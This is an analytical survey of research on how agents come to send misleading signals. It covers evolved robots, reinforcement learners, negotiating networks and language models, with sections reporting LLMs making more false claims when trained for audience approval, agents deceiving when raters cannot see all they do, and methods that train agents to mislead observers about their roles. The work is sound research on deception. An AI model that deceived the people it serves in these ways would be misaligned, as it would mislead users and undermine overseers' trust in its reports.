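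When the sender and receiver have fully opposed interests, cheap talk conveys nothing useful at equilibrium. Suppose the sender sees a coin toss and wins if the receiver guesses it wrong. If the messages helped the receiver guess right more than half the time, the sender could do better by sending the same message after every toss. The receiver can therefore ignore the messages at equilibrium.

Nobody is systematically fooled in these equilibria, because the receiver interprets "low" correctly. Misleading signals can last only if something else keeps the receiver responding to them.

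### When a receiver should keep listening

One possibility is that senders differ in their interests. Suppose food is present half the time. A fraction *p* of senders have the same interests as the receiver and signal only when there is food. The rest have opposed interests and always signal. The receiver gains 1 by approaching when there is food, loses 2 by approaching when there is none, and gets 0 by staying away.

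A true signal occurs half the time, and a false one occurs with probability (1 − *p*)/2. Responding to signals therefore earns, per encounter,

1/2 − 2 × (1 − *p*)/2 = *p* − 1/2

The receiver should keep responding only while *p*, the share of aligned senders, is at least 1/2. When *p* is exactly 1/2, a signal means food two thirds of the time. If 80% of senders are aligned, one signal in six is false, and the receiver still gains half a point on average each time it responds.

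When there is no food, an opposed sender's signal is deceptive by Skyrms's definition. But the sender does the same thing every time and doesn't need to know whether there is food.

Misleading signals can also last if ignoring signals hurts the receiver. If the receiver lost half a point each time it missed food, it should keep responding as long as *p* was at least 1/4.

Slow adaptation has a similar effect for a while. If *p* drops from 0.8 to 0.4, a receiver that keeps responding loses only a tenth of a point per encounter, so it may take a long time to adjust. The opponents that Ahmadi and colleagues studied are an extreme case. They count past actions but ignore their order, so they can keep making the same mistake indefinitely.

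However, slow receivers do not necessarily lose in the long run. Vieira and Fontanari (2025), in *When Less is More*, simulated populations playing a version of the coin game, in which senders lie or tell the truth and receivers believe or disbelieve. Players copy more successful players in the same role, and are more likely to do so when the difference in payoff is larger. In an infinitely large population, lying spreads when most receivers believe, belief declines when most senders lie, and the levels of lying and belief cycle forever. In a finite population, one strategy eventually takes over in each role.

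The role with less at stake changes more slowly and is more likely to win. The faster role tends to settle on a single strategy, which the slower role can then exploit. This result depends on strategies changing only through copying, so that a strategy never returns once it has died out. If new strategies keep appearing, a slow receiver may still be exploited.

### Robots that shine away from the food

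Evolved robots are the clearest case of agents sending misleading signals without modelling anyone's beliefs. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, evolved robot controllers in a simulator and later ran one on real machines. Ten robots at a time searched a three-metre square arena for food while avoiding poison. Both sources gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Each robot gained a point for every 50 milliseconds it spent at the food and lost a point for every 50 milliseconds at the poison.

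Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light carried no direct penalty, but only eight robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed each other away. A robot that led others to the food could therefore end up worse off.

The controllers were neural networks with ten inputs. Two detected food and poison, and the other eight measured the red and blue light in each of four directions. Three outputs controlled the robot's two tracks and its blue light. The network computed each output from a weighted sum of the inputs, and the blue light came on if its output was above zero. Only the 30 weights evolved.

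The controller's only memory was in the food and poison inputs, which faded to half their value about 0.7 seconds after the robot moved away. It had no variable for what another robot might expect, so it falls in the simplest grade on the four-grade scale, but it could still mislead other robots without one. For example, positive weights from the red-light inputs to the blue light, with a large negative weight from the food input, would make a robot shine its blue light everywhere except at the food.

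Floreano and colleagues started with random weights and bred 100 colonies over 500 generations, repeating each experiment 20 times. In one version, each colony's robots were genetically identical and the researchers selected whole colonies for breeding, so robots gained nothing by competing with their neighbours. Useful signals evolved. In 12 of the 20 runs, robots lit up near the food and others approached the light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those the others avoided the light.

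In another version, the robots in a colony were unrelated and selection favored the best individuals. In all 20 runs, robots tended to turn on their blue lights when far from the food, and in 17 of them, robots still tended to approach blue light. These colonies gathered significantly less food than colonies with disabled lights. The lights still improved performance when colonies had only identical robots or only colony-level selection, so the harm appeared only when both sources of shared interest were missing.

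Floreano and colleagues suggest that robots continued to approach a light that led them away from food because the attraction had evolved first. Early robots shone at random, but as they became better at finding food they gathered around it, so there was more blue light there and approaching it became a good way to find food. Only then could a robot reduce the competition by shining somewhere else. The attraction weakened significantly over the last 200 generations, as one would expect if the receivers were slowly adapting.

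In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) tested the first part of this explanation with unrelated robots, which they forced to shine at random half the time. After the second generation, blue light was always stronger near the food than elsewhere, and after the ninth, the robots were significantly attracted to the light.

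Mitri and colleagues then let the use of the light evolve. They measured how well the pattern of blue light around a robot predicted the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). This measure peaked at 0.12 in generation 16 and then fell sharply, as the robots evolved to conceal the food. From generation 53 on, they were less likely to emit light at the food than at the poison, and in almost every generation less likely than elsewhere in the arena.

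The concealment never became complete. As the light became less informative, other robots responded to it less, so a robot that shone at the food lost less by doing so, and selection against shining there weakened. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never shone at the food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. Blue light was therefore still weakly associated with food, and robots remained slightly attracted to it. The robots that shone at the food kept the light informative, as the aligned senders did in the earlier example, although their interests were the same as the other robots'.

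The other robots' reactions shaped the signals only through selection, so a deceptive robot would keep using its light by the same rule even among robots that ignored it, just as a poker program with a finished strategy table would keep following that table whoever its opponents were.

### Reinforcement learners that stop talking

When programs that learn by reinforcement have conflicting interests, they often end up sending meaningless messages. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of neural networks to divide up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had private values for the items. The agents took turns for four to ten rounds, and either could accept the other's latest proposal. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

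Selfish agents were rewarded for the value of their own share, and prosocial agents for the total value both received. In one condition, agents could see each other's proposals, which were binding. In another, they could not see the proposals and could exchange only non-binding strings of arbitrary symbols. The table shows the average joint reward as a fraction of the best possible.

| Agents | No communication | Symbols only | Proposals and symbols |
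|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The symbols did not help the selfish agents, who mostly repeated a single symbol and took turns claiming everything. To check whether the messages contained information, Cao and colleagues trained classifiers to predict each agent's private values from the messages. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. For the selfish pair, the classifiers were right 21% of the time for the agent who moved first and 25% for the other. For the prosocial pair, they were right 26% and 81% of the time, because the second agent had learned to report its values and the first had learned to listen.

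A classifier of this kind can learn any consistent code, including a systematic lie such as asking for cherries whenever the agent wanted peppers. The selfish agents' messages were therefore close to noise, as Crawford and Sobel's result would suggest when interests conflict enough. Cao and colleagues suspected that repeated games might change this, since an agent could then punish a partner whose proposals did not match its messages.

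However, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* that agents' messages can give information about their own next action without affecting the other agent. A misleading signal has to influence the receiver as well as carry information.

Selfish agents could still take advantage of prosocial ones. Cao and colleagues trained one agent against a community of ten, and sometimes gave it a label identifying its partner. When only one of the ten was prosocial and the agents exchanged only proposals, the label raised a selfish first mover's reward against that partner from 0.81 to 0.96 of the maximum. The network's learned representations of its partners grouped them by whether they were selfish or prosocial. This information about each partner concerns what it is rewarded for, not what it believes.

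*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) shows that learning agents can still communicate to some extent when their interests conflict. In its game, the sender and receiver each have a target on a circle, and the receiver chooses a point. The targets can be anywhere from 0° apart, when the players' interests are identical, to 180° apart, when they are fully opposed. If the receiver learns nothing from the messages, each player misses their target by 90° on average. With targets 60° apart, a point halfway between them would leave each player with an error of only 30°. With targets 180° apart, the two errors always add up to 180°, so reducing one player's error increases the other's by the same amount.

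Noise leaves both players at the 90° baseline. Communication brings both below it, while manipulation helps the sender and leaves the receiver worse off than if it had ignored the messages. Standard learning algorithms learned to communicate in partly competitive games, and they communicated more when the players' interests overlapped more. An attempt in the same work to replicate Cao and colleagues' results failed, so the exact figures in the table above may depend on training details.

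### Exaggeration that never settles

Crawford and Sobel's equilibria may also not predict well how a learning sender behaves. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a sender that uses Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how much reward each message has brought in each situation and favours the messages that brought the most. The receiver always knows the sender's current strategy and responds optimally.

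If the sender is biased, no equilibrium with vague categories is stable under this kind of learning. In simulations, the sender typically used one message for all high values and almost fully revealed the low ones, but kept changing how it did so. Suppose the possible values include 0.4 and 0.5, each has its own message, and the sender wants the receiver's action to be 0.1 above the true value. When the value is 0.4, the message for 0.5 gives the sender a higher payoff, so the sender begins to use it. The receiver then interprets that message as a value between 0.4 and 0.5, which changes the payoff from every message, and the sender adjusts again.

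Both players did better in these simulations than in the best of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. The sender was always learning to exaggerate, but the receiver was never wrong on average, because it adjusted to each change immediately. A receiver that adjusted more slowly would be misled until it caught up.

Exaggeration can arise even without a conflict of interest. The algorithm occasionally tries messages at random, so a sensible receiver never trusts a message completely and acts more cautiously than it suggests. The algorithm then learns to overstate its reports to compensate. With or without such a conflict, it can learn to exaggerate using only a table of past payoffs, which has no entry for the receiver's beliefs.

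### Language models without a reward for deceiving

Several recent experiments test whether language models deceive when they aren't rewarded for it. These models have already learned from human writing, so a false statement in a game may come from that earlier training rather than from what the model learned by playing.

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a game about sustainability announced what they would do on their next turn. When the rules did not permit lying, 44% of the announcements were false, compared with 65% when the rules allowed it. Most of the increase came from announcements that named one target before the agent attacked another, which rose from 17% to 34% of all announcements. But an agent whose announcement was false may have changed its plan after making it, and the rates don't show whether the false announcements influenced anyone.

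*When Agents Lie* (2026) followed models over ten rounds of six games. In one game, Diners, a Claude model broke fewer of its commitments as the rounds went on, and its trust score rose from 1.00 to 2.92. A GPT model in the same game often broke its commitments from the start, and its trust score stayed between about 1.0 and 1.2. The GPT model's behavior resembles cheap talk between players with conflicting interests, in which false messages continue because sending them carries no penalty, though few players believe them. In another game, the GPT model became more deceptive over time as others revealed that they were willing to volunteer. These changes may reflect sensitivity to prompt wording rather than strategic learning.

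There is also some evidence that liars do better when most of their statements are honest. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language models competed in bidding, and deception was common even when the instructions didn't mention it. Under those instructions, one group of high-performing models won 80% of the time, with a deception density of 0.36. When the instructions allowed deception, the density rose to 0.62 and the win rate fell to 66%. This fits the food example, in which responding to signals stops being worthwhile when too many are false, though the change in instructions may have had other effects too.

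Experiments that train the models give more direct evidence. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) reports that training for task success alone raised the deception rate to nearly 100% in tasks where raters could not see everything the agent did.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model played an audience of 20 people, who each chose between two messages. The training reinforced whichever message the majority preferred. It did not directly reward falsehood, and the instructions told the models to be truthful. El and Zou used a separate language model to check the messages against the original product descriptions, biographies and news articles, and had people validate its judgements.

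A second training method also taught the model to predict what the audience members thought of the messages. The table shows how often each model's messages contained false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Before training | Trained on preferred messages | Also trained to predict the audience's thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
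| Elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The rates rose in five of the six rows, but most of the messages remained accurate. The audience never found out that a claim was false and never became more suspicious, so it resembled a receiver that does not adapt. The experiment therefore fits the conditions for lasting deception but does not test what would happen if the audience adapted.

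False claims did not always explain the messages' success. Qwen's sales pitches became misleading more often, but their win rate rose by at most about half a percentage point. Llama's social media posts became more popular while their rate of false claims fell. In a hidden-role game described in the next section, agents that were not rewarded for deception mostly did not deceive.

The last two columns are relevant to whether a model needs to represent what its audience thinks in order to mislead it. Models that also learned to predict the audience's thoughts made more false claims than models trained on preferred messages alone in three rows, fewer in two and the same number in one. The models became more misleading even without this extra training, and adding it had no consistent effect. However, a model that can predict an audience's thoughts may not use those predictions when it writes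 a message.

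## Does it help to build in a model of what others believe?

Several researchers have used belief models for a more specific purpose than El and Zou did, either to calculate the training reward or to choose each move. Some of them used hidden-role games, in which players do not know who is on which side.

### A bonus for misleading observers

Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, gave agents a bonus for actions that would mislead others about their role. They call the method Bayesian belief manipulation. If an agent on the red team takes action *a*, an observer who follows Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of "red" by the Bayes factor

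ρ = π_red(*a*) / Σ_z P(*z*) π_z(*a*)

Here π_z(*a*) is the probability that a player with role *z* takes action *a*, and P(*z*) is the probability the observer assigned to that role beforehand. The agent's bonus is −log ρ, which is positive when the action makes the agent's true role look less likely.

Suppose the observer thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent is red. In this situation, red players shoot 60% of the time and all others 10% of the time. The overall probability of a shot is then 22.5%, so ρ is 0.6/0.225, or 2.67. If the agent shoots, the observer's belief that it is red rises to 67%, and the agent's bonus is −0.98. If the agent does not shoot, the belief falls to 13% and the bonus is +0.66.

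An agent that follows the red strategy shoots 60% of the time, so its average bonus is −0.32. If it starts shooting only 10% of the time, like everyone else, while the observer still expects 60%, its average bonus rises to +0.50. Once the observer learns of the change, the agent's actions carry no information and the bonus is zero. The average bonus can be positive only if the observer is mistaken about the agent's strategy or situation.

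In a game with limited vision, observers are often mistaken about what the agent can see. Suppose a red player shoots at a target its team is supposed to kill while an opponent is nearby. The shot reveals the player's role if the opponent knows the player can see the target, but it may look harmless if the opponent doesn't know the target is there. The agent therefore has to estimate what the opponent thinks the agent can see, which is second-order theory of mind.

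Aitchison and colleagues trained a separate network, the deception module, to make these estimates. It predicted each player's role and next action, and what the other players were predicting about the agent. The other players' actual predictions were the correct answers during training. This goes beyond an ideal observer's inference and comes close to the fourth grade, a model of particular opponents' beliefs.

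### Rescue the General

Aitchison and colleagues tested the bonus in Rescue the General, a game they designed. In the main version, one red, one green and four blue soldiers move around a grid and see only a few tiles in each direction. The blue soldiers know which direction the general is in, and at least two of them must work together to drag him to the edge of the map. The red soldier must kill the general but doesn't know where he is. The green soldier gets a point for each tree it harvests. Only red can see which team the others belong to, and the soldiers cannot talk. Red scores 10 if the general dies, 5 if time runs out and −10 if blue rescues him.

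Red received the bonus in four of the eight training runs. The researchers set the bonus to make up roughly a quarter of red's reward.

After training without the bonus, blue players gave each player's true role an average probability of 0.707, compared with 0.617 after training with it. A blue player who ignored everything it saw and used only the number of soldiers on each team would have scored 0.659. This suggests that the deceptive red player left blue worse informed than if it had seen nothing, although the 95% interval for the result with the bonus (± 0.08) includes 0.659.

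Red's average score rose only from −8.71 to −7.21. If every game had ended in a killing or a rescue, red would have won about 14% of games instead of 6%. The improvement appeared only at the end of training. Blue took longer to learn a winning strategy against deceptive opponents but ended up equally successful.

The design of the experiment may explain part of the gap between the two results. Blue's role predictions came from its own deception module, which shared no weights with the network that chose its moves, so red could mislead the module without necessarily misleading that network. The researchers also measured the predictions during training, when blue faced the red player it had trained with, but measured scores against opponents from all eight runs. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that a larger bonus might raise red's score or distract red from winning.

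The researchers also calculated the bonus each player would have earned in runs without it and on teams that did not receive it. Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. Either deception was worth less to red than the researchers had expected, or an effective form was hard to discover. Blue players behaved honestly, since they had to recognise each other to cooperate.

The green player started out honest and became steadily more deceptive, although it never received a bonus and had no conflict with either team. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had begun to pass itself off as green, so green had to look like something else to avoid being shot by blue. This explanation best fits the runs in which red received the bonus, because red learned a deceptive strategy only in those runs.

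Green's behaviour shows that ordinary game rewards can produce misleading actions even when they include no model of beliefs. The researchers discarded red's deception module after training, so even red played without one, choosing its moves with a recurrent network that received only red's own observations. That network may have learned to track blue's suspicions, but the results do not show whether it did.

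### Letting the game decide what to reveal

A fixed bonus for deception can reward the wrong behaviour, since a player may want enemies to misjudge its role but allies to recognise it. In May 2026, Sane and colleagues addressed this with a LOLA-style method called Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping, which still tracks other players' beliefs but uses the game's own reward to determine which way to push them.

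1. After each of the agent's actions, use Bayes' rule to update an estimate of what every observer believes about the agent's role.
2. Train a second network, the belief critic, to predict the agent's future reward from its own observation and those estimated beliefs.
3. Follow the beliefs through *k* of the agent's actions, and calculate how a small change in its strategy would alter the final beliefs and therefore the predicted reward.
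4. Adjust the strategy in the direction that raises the predicted reward, in addition to the usual reinforcement learning update.

The adjustment favours concealment if the critic predicts more reward when observers are unsure of the agent's role, and openness if it predicts more reward when they recognise the agent.

The adjustment has little effect on observers who are already nearly certain. If an observer assigns probability *b* to a role, a small increase in the log-probability of the observed action under that role raises *b* at a rate of *b*(1 − *b*). The rate is 0.22 when *b* is 67%, but only 0.02 when *b* is 98%.

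Looking further ahead also lets mistakes add up. Sane and colleagues prove that after *k* steps, the estimated probabilities differ from the observer's by at most 2*k*ε in total, where ε is the largest error in the log-probabilities at any one step. If ε is 0.05, the bound is 0.1 for one step and 0.5 for five, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 2.

The researchers compared the method with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained only on the game's reward, and with PPO plus the older deception bonus. One of the games was a five-player version of Avalon with two spies and three loyal players. A leader proposes a team for a mission, everyone votes on it, and any spy on an approved team can secretly make the mission fail. The first side to win three missions wins the game, and the spies also win if the players reject five proposals in a row. The players cannot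 talk, so only their proposals, votes and mission results can reveal their roles. One spy used the method being tested.

The table shows win rates with standard errors. In the last two rows, the agent separately estimated what each observer thought it could see. In the other belief-shaping rows, it used its own view in place of every observer's.

| Training method | Avalon | Rescue the General |
|---|---|---|
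| PPO, game reward only | 0.343 ± 0.032 | 0.101 ± 0.042 |
| PPO with the deception bonus | 0.243 ± 0.098 | 0.047 ± 0.011 |
| Belief shaping, *k* = 1 | 0.363 ± 0.110 | 0.185 ± 0.073 |
| Belief shaping, *k* = 3 | 0.423 ± 0.088 | 0.205 ± 0.138 |
| Belief shaping, *k* = 5 | 0.413 ± 0.039 | 0.066 ± 0.016 |
| Belief shaping, *k* = 1, separate estimates | 0.557 ± 0.048 | – |
| Belief shaping, *k* = 3, separate estimates | 0.507 ± 0.012 | – |

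The Avalon result with separate estimates is the most convincing. In three training runs with *k* = 1, the win rates were 0.49, 0.53 and 0.65, compared with 0.34, 0.29 and 0.40 for plain PPO. The basic version's advantage in Avalon is much less certain. In Rescue the General, the best average was twice PPO's, but its standard error was larger than the difference.

With *k* = 5, belief shaping did worse than plain PPO in Rescue the General. Sane and colleagues blame compounding errors, because the agent has to infer from a complicated image what others can see. In a third game, about collecting coins, they gave the agent a new role in every episode. Belief shaping with *k* = 1 or 3 did about as well as plain PPO, and the apparent gain with *k* = 5 was within the noise.

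Separate estimates for each observer raised the average win rate in Avalon from 0.363 to 0.557 with *k* = 1 and from 0.423 to 0.507 with *k* = 3. This suggests that modelling individual observers instead of a generic one can help, although the basic version's results varied too much to show by how much. The opponents had trained alongside the agent, so each side had adapted to the other. Sane and colleagues leave open whether the strategies would work on unfamiliar opponents.

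As in the earlier method, the belief calculations affect the strategy only during training. The network that chooses the agent's actions takes the agent's observation and role as inputs, but not the estimated beliefs.

### Why the fixed bonus may have hurt

In both games, the agents with the deception bonus won less often than agents without it. Sane and colleagues argue that an agent that tries to look innocent at every step acts so cautiously that observers can easily see through it. The win rates alone cannot confirm this, and there is a simpler explanation.

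The bonus rewards an agent for lowering an observer's belief in its true role, whether or not this helps it win. Each step's bonus is the logarithm of the ratio of the old belief to the new one, so the intermediate beliefs cancel out over a whole game. Ignoring discounting, an agent that lowers the belief from 25% to 5% earns log 5, or 1.61. A spy in Avalon could earn this by voting like a loyal player and never making a mission fail, but it would usually lose the game. A belief critic trained on game rewards would learn that a spy gains little from looking innocent if it never uses the trust.

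However, the evidence that the bonus does harm is weak. In Avalon, agents with the bonus won 44%, 15% and 14% of games in the three runs, and the first run beat every run of plain PPO. The average win rates with the bonus and with plain PPO differ by about one standard error. Sane and colleagues also tuned the strength of each method separately, and they caution that the settings are not comparable.

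Sane and colleagues' result in Rescue the General conflicts with that of Aitchison and colleagues, who found that the bonus slightly improved red's score. The length of training may matter, because Aitchison and colleagues saw the improvement only near the end of runs of 300 million interactions, while Sane and colleagues trained for 150 million steps, half as long if the two papers count in the same way.

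### Planning through another agent's beliefs

An agent can also use a belief model while it plays, and the standard framework for this is the interactive POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes an agent that cannot see the full state of its environment and plans using probabilities for what is hidden. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011, first published in 2005) extends this to several agents by counting the other agents' beliefs, preferences and intended actions among the hidden facts. If no other agents are present, it reduces to an ordinary POMDP.

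Because the other agents may hold beliefs about the first agent's beliefs, and so on, the framework needs a stopping point. An agent at the lowest level does not model anyone's mind, and an agent at any higher level models agents at the levels below.

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) used this framework in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* to study a buyer who hides what he wants from a seller. The buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it, gaining the fruit's value to him minus the distance. The seller sees his choice and the distances, but not how much he likes each fruit. She then sets a price for each, and he buys one. His values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

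Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. For simplicity, suppose also that agents always take the option that looks best to them, although the buyers in the simulations sometimes chose the other fruit. A naive buyer walks to the orange and gains 0.5. A seller who assumes the buyer is naive concludes that the orange is worth at least 9 to him and charges about 9. The buyer gains another 0.5 from the purchase, for a total of about 1.

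A buyer who can predict the seller's reasoning walks to the apple instead and loses 0.5. The seller now concludes only that the apple is worth more than 1 to him, so she charges about 5 for each fruit. He buys the orange and gains 4.5, for a total of about 4.

This is feigned disinterest, and the buyer's only reward is the value of the fruit minus the costs. He computes what the seller will infer and chooses the action with the best overall result. He also represents a false belief, since the seller takes him for a naive buyer, a mistake that an ideal observer who knew his strategy would not make. His model therefore belongs to the fourth grade, although Alon and colleagues gave him the seller's type in advance, so he did not have to learn it from her behaviour.

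At the next level, the seller expects this trick. When the apple is very close, she knows the buyer will choose it whatever he prefers, so she learns nothing from his choice and prices the two fruits equally. If he walks to a distant fruit, she treats this as strong evidence that he likes it, because he would otherwise have picked the nearer one.

In the example, the sceptical seller still charges about 5 for the orange. She no longer holds a false belief, but the buyer still benefits from hiding his preference, much as in equilibrium bluffing.

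A buyer who anticipates the sceptical seller has little room to deceive her. He can mislead her slightly when the fruits are about equally far away, but otherwise he has to behave much like the buyer she expects, or she will charge him a high price for the fruit he prefers. Alon and colleagues suggest that the benefits of deeper reasoning level off in games like this one.

They also point out that the deception arose because the buyer wanted low prices and the seller wanted high ones, not from theory of mind alone. The trick didn't strictly need a model of the seller either, since the first buyer to use it follows a rule that depends only on the distances and his own preferences. A reinforcement learner that played many rounds against the same type of seller could store that rule in a table. A buyer with a belief model can work out the trick before playing any rounds, if the model describes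 the seller correctly.

### The cost of reasoning too deeply

Deeper reasoning can do harm if an agent's model of the other player is wrong. Each agent in the fruit game assumes that the other reasons exactly one level below it, so a sceptical seller who meets a naive buyer will discount an honest signal. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* found that, in simulations of repeated interactions, overly cautious agents suspected honest partners of trickery and lost rewards as a result.

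The amount of computation also grows quickly. According to Alon and colleagues, an agent that reasons *k* levels deep and considers *M* possible models of the other agent has to solve *M*^*k* planning problems, which is 1,000 for ten models and three levels. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) describes a way to reduce the work by tracking a random sample of the possible beliefs at each level, but the agent still has to compare the same number of strategies.

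### How many levels are worth having?

In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) measured the benefit of each extra level of theory of mind by having simulated agents play competitive games against each other. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent without theory of mind expects his opponent to repeat her recent moves and plays whatever beats them. A first-order agent expects her to reason this way about him. If he has mostly played rock, he predicts that she will choose paper, so he chooses scissors. A second-order agent expects her to make a first-order prediction about him, and so on.

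The first-order agent stores an estimate of what its opponent expects it to do. After each round, it multiplies the old probabilities by 1 − λ, where λ is its learning speed, and adds λ to the probability of the move it just made. If λ is 0.6 and the estimated probability for scissors is 0.1, playing scissors raises the estimate to 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6, or 0.64. The estimate is therefore a weighted record of the agent's own moves, but it serves as a belief model because the agent uses it to work out the opponent's best response.

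The player also assumes that his opponent learns as fast as he does, which is often false. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, this error did him little harm. A rough model of her beliefs was enough, as long as it predicted her move.

De Weerd and colleagues ran 20-round matches of rock-paper-scissors and of two five-move versions of it. They also ran 50-game matches of a bidding game in which each player has tokens numbered 1 to 5 and uses one per round. The higher number wins the round.

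First-order agents usually beat opponents without theory of mind, and second-order agents usually beat first-order ones. Third-order agents had only a small advantage over second-order ones. In the bidding game, where scores ran from −1 to 1, third-order agents averaged above 0.1 only against opponents that did not learn. Fourth-order agents gained almost nothing from the extra level.

The pattern also appeared with five moves, so the small number of moves in rock-paper-scissors does not explain it. De Weerd and colleagues attribute it to agents changing levels during a match. When a second-order agent faces a third-order one, its predictions start to fail, so it loses confidence in them and returns to simpler play. Its opponent adjusts, the predictions begin to work again, and the second-order agent changes back. This switching makes the second-order agent hard to predict, even for an opponent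 that can reason more deeply.

The benefits depend on a predictable opponent. In all four games, a player who chooses moves at random breaks even on average, whatever the opponent thinks. One of the five-move games gave players two equally good responses to every move, and theory of mind generally helped less there. De Weerd and colleagues also found that in simple games such as rock-paper-scissors, an agent seemed to gain more from remembering its opponent's past behaviour than from modelling the opponent's mind, but in the bidding game, modelling had benefits that memory did not provide.

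A later study, *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022), tested how the benefit changes when the situation varies. Two agents compete to trade coloured chips with a third, which accepts whichever offer benefits it most. The agents need particular colours to cross a board of 25 tiles. When the board, chips and goals stayed the same for 1,001 games, an agent without theory of mind gained 14.8 points from trading in the final game. An agent with first-order theory of mind gained 16.8 against a competitor without theory of mind.

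When everything changed from game to game, the agent without theory of mind gained nothing, while the first-order agent gained 22.0 against the same kind of competitor. There were 5²⁵ possible boards, so an agent had rarely seen the next board, even after 1,000 games. The first-order agent could still work out what another player would want on an unfamiliar board. Second-order and third-order reasoning added smaller benefits, and fourth-order reasoning did not help significantly.

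The comparison probably exaggerates how much an agent needs an explicit model, because the simpler agent learned about each board separately. A neural network trained on many boards could learn which offers tend to succeed and apply this to new boards. But the result fits the earlier example of the poker opponent who reads a log of the program's hands.

Better modelling of others' beliefs did not always help the agents that used it. On the unchanging board, two competing agents without theory of mind gained 15.0 points each, and the player who received their offers gained 21.4. When both agents used second-order theory of mind, they gained 14.4 each and the recipient gained 28.1. Each agent predicted that its rival would make a generous offer and raised its own.

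In negotiations where the players do not know each other's goals, second-order theory of mind may matter more than first-order. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2017), in *Negotiating with other minds*, found that first-order theory of mind was of limited use in this setting. Second-order agents did much better because they could consider what a partner would learn about their interests from their offers. People who negotiated with the agents also used second-order reasoning when their partner did.

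## Did negotiating agents learn to deceive, and did they model their partners?

De Weerd and colleagues built theory of mind into their negotiating agents. The best-known claim that a negotiating program learned to deceive is about neural networks with no such component. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained networks at Facebook to bargain in English and reported in *Deal or No Deal?* that the networks had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design".

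### Deal or No Deal

In their task, two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 for the whole collection, and every item is worth something to at least one player. The players exchange messages until one of them marks the deal as agreed, and then each separately enters the division. If the entries differ, both players score zero. After ten turns they can also give up, and both score zero.

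Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues between paid online workers and trained a network to imitate them. For each dialogue, the network received only one player's values and learned to predict both speakers' words, one at a time. The resulting model wrote fluent English but compromised too readily, so the researchers tried two ways of making it bargain better.

The first was reinforcement learning, in which one copy of the network negotiated with the imitation model. Training made the copy's words more probable if they led to a better score than its recent average. The imitation model stayed fixed because when both networks learned, their language drifted away from English.

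The second method, called rollouts, works while the program negotiates. At each turn, the network generates ten possible messages and simulates the rest of the conversation five times for each, writing both sides itself. It then sends the message with the highest average score.

The table shows each version's average score followed by its partner's, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

| Version | Against the imitation model | Against people | Agreement with people |
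|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

The version with both methods outscored its human partners, but it scored no higher against them than the imitation model did. When it reached a deal, it averaged 8.0 points to its partner's 7.1, but it reached one only 57.2% of the time, compared with 80.1% for pairs of people. Many people chose to score nothing rather than give in to a partner who would not compromise. The imitation model almost always agreed to a deal, so neither training nor rollouts prepared the network for partners who would walk away.

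### The evidence for feigned interest

Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" in which a network showed interest in an item worth nothing to it and later gave the item up as if compromising. They don't report how often this happened or compare it with how often the imitation model or the human players did the same.

The paper's one printed example has four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat is worth 5 points to the network, and everything else is worth 0. For the human, each book is worth 1 point, each hat 2 and the ball 2. The network offers the human the ball in return for everything else, and the human refuses. The network then asks for only the hats, and the human accepts. The network scores 10 and the human 6.

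The network never said that it valued the books. The only literally false statement in the exchange was the human's claim that the ball would bring no points. But the network's opening demand could have misled the human, since people usually ask for things they want, and it could have made the second offer look generous.

The network may instead have simply learned to ask for a lot, which would produce the same conversation. It scores 10 whether it gets the hats alone or the hats and the books, so its reward gives it no reason to leave the books out of its first demand. To show that demanding the books helped, the researchers would have needed to replace that demand with a request for the hats alone and compare the final scores.

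### A model of the partner, or a habit?

Lewis and colleagues write that deceit "requires hypothesising the other agent's beliefs" and that children learn it relatively late. But no part of their program was designed to form such hypotheses, and rollouts can select a misleading message without them.

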